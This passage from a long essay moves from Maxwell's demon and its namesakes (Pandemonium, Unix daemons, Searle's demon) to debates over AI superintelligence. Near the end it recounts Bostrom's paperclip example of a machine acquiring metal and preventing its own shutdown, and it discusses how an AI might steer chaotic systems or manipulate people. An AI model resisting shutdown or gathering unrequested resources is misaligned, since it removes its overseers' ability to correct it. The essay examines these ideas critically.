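The two lines of work also had common origins. Selfridge had shared lodgings with Pitts, and he told Husbands in an interview that McCulloch and Pitts had been the first to tackle cognition, in papers of 1943 and 1947. In his first paper on pattern recognition, from 1955, Selfridge already explained how a computer could recognise a square from features such as corners and lines. He discussed this work regularly with McCulloch, Pitts and Jerome Lettvin, who were studying how cells in a frog's eye respond to moving edges and small dark objects. Selfridge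 therefore had the main idea, and knew of some related biology, at least three years before he presented it as a hall of demons. He doesn't mention Maxwell in the interview.

The word "demon" may still have helped other people to think. In the discussion at Teddington, John McCarthy, who had recently named artificial intelligence, suggested that the activity inside each demon might correspond to unconscious thought, and what the demons shout to one another to conscious thought. A table of weights seems less likely to have prompted that suggestion.

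The word "demon" certainly helped Pandemonium to spread. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* gives two reasons for the model's fame: its structure turned out to resemble the brain's in some important ways, and Selfridge described it entertainingly. Mind Hacks' *pandemoniums friendly demons* (2021) adds that people know it best from Leanne Hinton's drawings of the demons in a 1977 psychology textbook, and that it inspired the neural network research that led to modern machine learning. Selfridge said in 2006 that the idea was powerful and people liked it, "but nobody uses it". He probably meant the design itself, since layers of feature detectors with adjustable weights were common by then. But neural network researchers could have got these from Rosenblatt and from biology, so Pandemonium's fame is weak evidence that the idea of demons drove the field.

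Selfridge also thought that programs lacked the purpose that demons in stories have. A Pandemonium demon "shouts" only in the sense that it produces a large number. Nearly fifty years after he invented Pandemonium, he was still looking for a way to make software care about what it did.

### Background daemons and watchful demons

Programmers at MIT began to use the word for a kind of computer program in about 1963. Fernando Corbató's group was developing a time-sharing system, which let many people use one computer at once, and it needed programs that would do chores without being asked. One of the first copied users' files to tape. Corbató, who had trained as a physicist, later explained that the group "fancifully" named these programs after Maxwell's demon because it worked tirelessly in the background. People made up the expansion of "daemon" as "disk and execution monitor" afterwards.

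The Unix operating system adopted the name "daemon" in the 1970s. A typical daemon waits for a condition and then acts. For example, the cron daemon checks the time every minute and runs any command that is due. Other daemons deliver mail, and the header of Sowa's 1988 message about the history of demons lists its sender as "daemon" on a computer at Berkeley.

Maxwell's demon certainly influenced the name here, because Corbató said so. The name was a joke between people who knew some physics, and they would have needed backups whatever they called the program that made them. A daemon breaks no physical law and uses electricity like any other program, so it resembles Maxwell's being only in working continuously.

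In artificial intelligence, "demon" became a technical term for something similar. In Eugene Charniak's 1972 MIT thesis on how a computer might understand children's stories, a demon was a rule that stayed inactive until a matching fact arrived. When a story mentioned a piggy bank, his design set up demons that waited for related facts, such as somebody shaking it, and then inferred that the person wanted money. Carl Hewitt's programming language Planner, also from MIT, had the same mechanism under the name "antecedent theorems".

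Some programs resemble the older demons more closely. Crease describes one that his colleague Elyse Graham planned to teach students to write. The program, only a few lines long, tricks two devices on a network into sending their messages through it, so that it can read and add to them. It is a go-between that tampers with messages, like the demons Canales and Krajewski describe.

Canales stretches the comparison much further when she finds Maxwell's demon in Jeff Bezos's advice to treat irreversible decisions as "one-way doors". But Maxwell's demon lets molecules through in both directions and can reopen its door at any time. Bezos doesn't mention a demon in the passages she quotes.

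### Searle's demon

A demon is named after the philosopher John Searle, though he did not invent it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for arranging Chinese symbols. The answers convince Chinese speakers, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce intentionality, the property by which thoughts are about something, and that anything with intentionality must have "causal powers equal to those of the brain".

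The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the demon in one of the replies the journal printed alongside the article. He imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon watches each neuron, and whenever one should signal to the next, the demon stimulates the next one in just the right way. The woman talks and acts exactly as before. Crease writes that Searle's demon "consumes neural synapses", the junctions between neurons, but it is more accurate to say that the demon passes signals in their place.

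Haugeland asked whether the woman still understands what she says. The demon, like the person in the Chinese room, needn't understand any of it. If Searle said she had stopped understanding, he would have to explain why the chemicals that normally carry the signals matter so much. If he said she still understood, something other than the usual brain chemistry could do part of the brain's job. Haugeland concluded that what matters is whether the parts affect one another in the right way, whatever they are made of.

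Searle answered that the woman still understands. Her neurons have the right causal powers, he wrote, and they "just need some help from the demon". He didn't think this damaged his argument, because the demon causes the neurons to fire, while a program only describes the firing. He accepted that some machines can think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* he wrote that "only a machine could think", and he counted brains as machines.

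In *Bedeviled*, Canales says that some people used Searle's demon to argue that machines could have minds equal to ours. This fairly describes where Haugeland's side of the argument leads, but it omits that Searle accepted the example and kept his conclusion. The example also falls well short of a machine mind, because the woman keeps all her neurons. To get closer to one, the demon would have to replace the neurons one at a time until none remained. At each step, Searle could ask whether the replacement still had the brain's causal powers or merely imitated their results. Nobody could settle this by watching the woman, since her behaviour would stay the same throughout.

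The demon Haugeland imagined in 1980, which could make neurons fire, did not lead to a device either. Surgeons in Paris had already implanted an electrical stimulator for a deaf patient's auditory nerve in 1957.

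## Canales on artificial intelligence, and what follows for fears of superintelligence, 2014–2026

### What Canales has said about AI

In October 2014 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Fortune reported the remark within days in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). In the longer version in TechRadar's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*, a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but it doesn't work out. According to *Living with our daemons*, an essay from the National Gallery of Victoria in Melbourne, technology journalists thought the metaphor was inaccurate and would make people afraid of computers.

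In her March 2022 lecture at Columbia, Canales used Musk's phrase as an example of people calling new technology demonic. "Poets and writers talk about technology as demonic," she said, according to Panfilio's report. This explains why Musk chose the word "demon", but it leaves out the point of his story, that the people who build AI will wrongly expect to control it. Musk's demon is closer to Canales's technical sense of the word than Carlyle's complaint about steam was, because Musk suspects the demon might be real.

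AI researchers had told such stories about themselves for decades. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* describes a 1977 conference where Oliver Selfridge, who invented Pandemonium, and three colleagues began their account of the field's history with the mechanical helpers of the Greek god Hephaestus and the golem of Prague.

Canales comes closest to discussing superintelligence in her February 2023 essay for Letras Libres, where she asks whether Babbage's engine was a kind of AI that might rival or even surpass people. She writes that Babbage, Lovelace and many later scientists never quite gave up the idea that calculating machines could become intelligent beings. When even supercomputers fell far short of Laplace's demon, the problem seemed to be only scale, so engineers connected computers in enormous farms. She adds that today's computers are stronger than the demon in some respects,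 but doesn't say which. The essay came out two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT but mentions no chatbot.

Canales doesn't say whether a machine that surpasses people would be dangerous. She attributes that worry to guests at Babbage's parties, but she turns next to Lovelace, a guest who was delighted with the machines and wrote to Babbage that she was working for him like the devil, "which perhaps I am".

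In her Big Think video, Canales says that history can help people separate what they should fear in AI from what belongs to a long tradition of building. This implies that some of the fear is justified. She has said little about AI since. The Institute of Art and Ideas' *On scientists and their demons* (2024) is an interview about discovery, invention and creativity, and its description doesn't mention AI. Searches found nothing by her on superintelligence, though they could easily have missed an untranscribed talk.

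### Whether ethics always comes too late

"Nobody knows where technology will go," Canales said at Columbia. She also said that ethical debate usually starts with whether to use a technology, and that "by then, it's too late" because the technology is already there. These claims are hard to combine, because if nobody can foresee where a technology will go, people who debate it early will often debate the wrong thing. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, arguing that people learn what harm a technology does only after it has become difficult to change.

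Canales hopes to escape the dilemma by studying what scientists imagine before they build it. This wouldn't have helped with X-rays, which nobody had imagined. It should work better for AI, because the field's founders wrote down what they wanted. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) quotes their 1955 proposal, in which they conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture let the founders avoid defending it. But it gave critics something to discuss, and they did so early. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Laboratories carried on much as before, so early debate wasn't enough in this case.

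"Too late" is also too strong. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs, which manufacturers had been putting in refrigerators for more than fifty years, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues in a Carnegie Council podcast that technology reflects decisions about what to build and who benefits. People continue to make such decisions after a device exists.

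In her Engelsberg Ideas essay, Canales discusses a case in which researchers had tried to prepare for surprises. She describes a 2015 paper about a coronavirus assembled from parts of two others, which made mice sicker than its creators expected. She then quotes an October 2021 letter in which Lawrence Tabak of the US National Institutes of Health called such a result "unexpected", and therefore outside the rules for research that deliberately makes viruses more dangerous. Canales conflates two experiments. A laboratory in North Carolina built the 2015 virus, with a co-author from Wuhan, while Tabak was writing about later work in Wuhan that his agency had funded through EcoHealth Alliance.

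Tabak's letter also describes a condition of the grant. If a virus grew about ten times better than expected, EcoHealth had to report it at once, and the agency would review the work. Tabak wrote that EcoHealth failed to report such growth promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. People can write a rule like this by deciding in advance which results would be alarming, without predicting what an experiment will show. Since 2023, some AI companies have published similar policies, which list abilities that would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. These policies have the same weakness as the rule for the Wuhan research, since they depend on someone reporting the result. A company that sets its own limits can also change them.

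### Old stories and real dangers

Even if Canales's history shows that fear of superintelligence is the latest version of an old fear, it does not follow that the fear is mistaken. Thelot (2026) makes a similar inference from religion in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot finds six stages in stories about the end of the world: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit this pattern, with mass unemployment as the trial, a superintelligence with the wrong goals as the threat, and the researcher who corrects its goals as the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of ancient anxieties.

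But one of Thelot's illustrations is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and asteroids are a real danger. One killed off most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. If the six stages fit real dangers as well as imaginary ones, we can't tell which kind AI is from the fact that it fits them.

Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the predictions came from religion rather than the study of machines, and because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

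The best-known argument for the danger doesn't depend on a prophecy. Thelot retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make more with more metal and fewer if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to acquire metal and prevent a shutdown, though nobody asked for either. A critic could reply that real systems won't pursue one goal so single-mindedly, or that engineers can train them to accept correction. Whether the critic is right depends on how the machines work, not on how old the story is.

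Canales's own examples also offer little comfort. The atomic bomb, which people called a demon of technology, killed well over 100,000 people in two cities. And if she is right that scientists try to build the powers they imagine, then an imagined superintelligence is worth taking seriously as a plan. The builders of AI have stated the aim themselves, unlike those of virtual reality. Thelot quotes OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as versatile as a person) benefits everyone, and Bostrom treats superintelligence as the next step after that.

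The comparison with demons gives little comfort for another reason. Physicists could argue against Maxwell's demon because it seemed to break the second law of thermodynamics, but a superintelligence only has to be much better than people at intellectual work, and no known law makes human ability the maximum. By Canales's strict definition it isn't a demon, and would be closer to one of Crease's placeholders. Physics can still rule out some of the powers people attribute to it, such as knowing the whole future.

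### Predicting and steering

Laplace's intelligence could foresee everything because it started with perfect information. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, ask what a machine could foresee if it had unlimited computing power but only imperfect measurements of the world. Their answer depends on chaos, the rapid growth of small errors in some systems.

Suppose an error of 10⁻¹⁵ doubles at every step. After *n* steps it is

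10⁻¹⁵ × 2ⁿ.

Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so it is about 10⁻¹² after ten steps, 10⁻⁹ after twenty and 1.1 after fifty. If 1 stands for the diameter of the Earth, the original error was about 13 nanometres, smaller than most viruses, and it has grown to the size of the planet. A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the range by only about ten steps, and doubling the range to a hundred steps would require an initial error of about 10⁻³⁰. A faster computer does not extend the range, because the error is in the measurement.

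Weather is the familiar example. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations work fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days do worse than a guess from local climate records. Some averages remain predictable, as they do for a life insurer. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, but they admit that whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic remains unsolved.

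Several readers objected in the comments that prediction is the wrong test. People build roofs to cope with weather they can't forecast. An expert pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after twenty bounces, but keeps it within reach of the flippers. Human con artists manipulate people without modeling anybody's neurons.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a machine can measure the same system only to within 0.001, a trillion times less precisely than before. If it measures once and then only watches, its error doubles at every step and its prediction is useless after about ten. If it instead measures at every step and gives the system a small push to cancel the deviation, at most 0.001 is left over, which grows to 0.002 before the next push. The machine can therefore hold the system near its target indefinitely, even though it still cannot predict what the system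 would do on its own more than about ten steps ahead.

Engineers already make use of sensitivity to small changes. In the 1980s NASA sent a spacecraft with little fuel to meet a comet, partly by using small pushes that later made a large difference to its path around the Earth and Moon. Laplace's example of successful prediction was also a comet, whose return Clairaut could predict but not influence.

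One commenter pointed out that a controller can steer a chaotic system only while in contact with it. If a machine needed constant conversation to influence a person, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end that influence. Other people can also push back, and may do so faster. The machine's power would therefore depend on what it could observe and affect as well as on its intelligence, which would make it more like Maxwell's demon than Laplace's.

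An AI could far exceed human ability without being omniscient. Another commenter imagined one that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed. It still couldn't reliably forecast the weather for a particular afternoon next July, but no government could compete with it.

Real systems are harder to place than either figure because their abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, from February 2026, argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. A system can fail in this way and still have outstanding general intelligence, and it can score excellently on one kind of test without having it. This complicates the comparison with demons, because a scientific demon has whatever power its inventor gives it, while researchers have to find out what an AI system can do,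 one kind of task at a time.

### Who does the summoning

Stuart's worry that demons can overshadow the scientists in Canales's book can be extended to responsibility for AI, because describing AI as a demon that acts for itself leaves out the people who made it. Musk's version doesn't quite do this, since a summoned demon needs a summoner. But his phrase "we are summoning the demon" spreads the blame over everyone, including people who have never built AI.

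James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes a sharper complaint in Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025). In extracts quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" that comes from "particular corridors of power" and has little to do with scientific consensus. He observes that the people predicting it most loudly are the ones building it. Once the public accepts it as inevitable, he argues, people stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists gets to decide the future.

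Musk's career fits O'Sullivan's argument well. He helped found OpenAI a year after his warning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and that July he announced his own AI company. But the letter also counts against the argument, because people who ask for a pause don't regard the technology as inevitable. Many people who warn about superintelligence, including Bostrom, don't run AI companies. And a company can profit from a true warning, so a motive is only a reason to check the claim.

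O'Sullivan also gives superintelligence a different origin from the one Canales gives computers. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence*, a draft wiki article (MBauwens, 2026), he traces it to the 1950s and the RAND Corporation, the American institute where strategists planned for nuclear war and, he says, came to think of intelligence as pure calculation. Canales finds that idea in Laplace, almost two centuries earlier. O'Sullivan's version has the advantage that the people and machines are on record. Allen Newell worked at RAND when he helped write the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, which ran on RAND's computer. This shows that some early AI research came from RAND, though Selfridge, McCulloch and Pitts came to the subject by other routes.

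Talk of demons can also point to the people responsible, depending on who is called the demon. Lanier compares an insurer to Maxwell's demon, and he says the same of banks and internet firms with giant computers. Because the demon here is the company itself, the reader knows who controls the door and who bears the risk.

Some scholars prefer to drop the imagined being altogether. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a March 2025 article in *Science*, treats large models as technologies for organising what people have already written and made, not as independent agents. Bender goes further and writes that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Both approaches make it easier to ask who built a system and who profits from it. They are less helpful when a company gives a system a goal and lets it act for hours without supervision. The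 company is still responsible for what happens, but to prevent harm, its engineers also need to know what the system is likely to do next.
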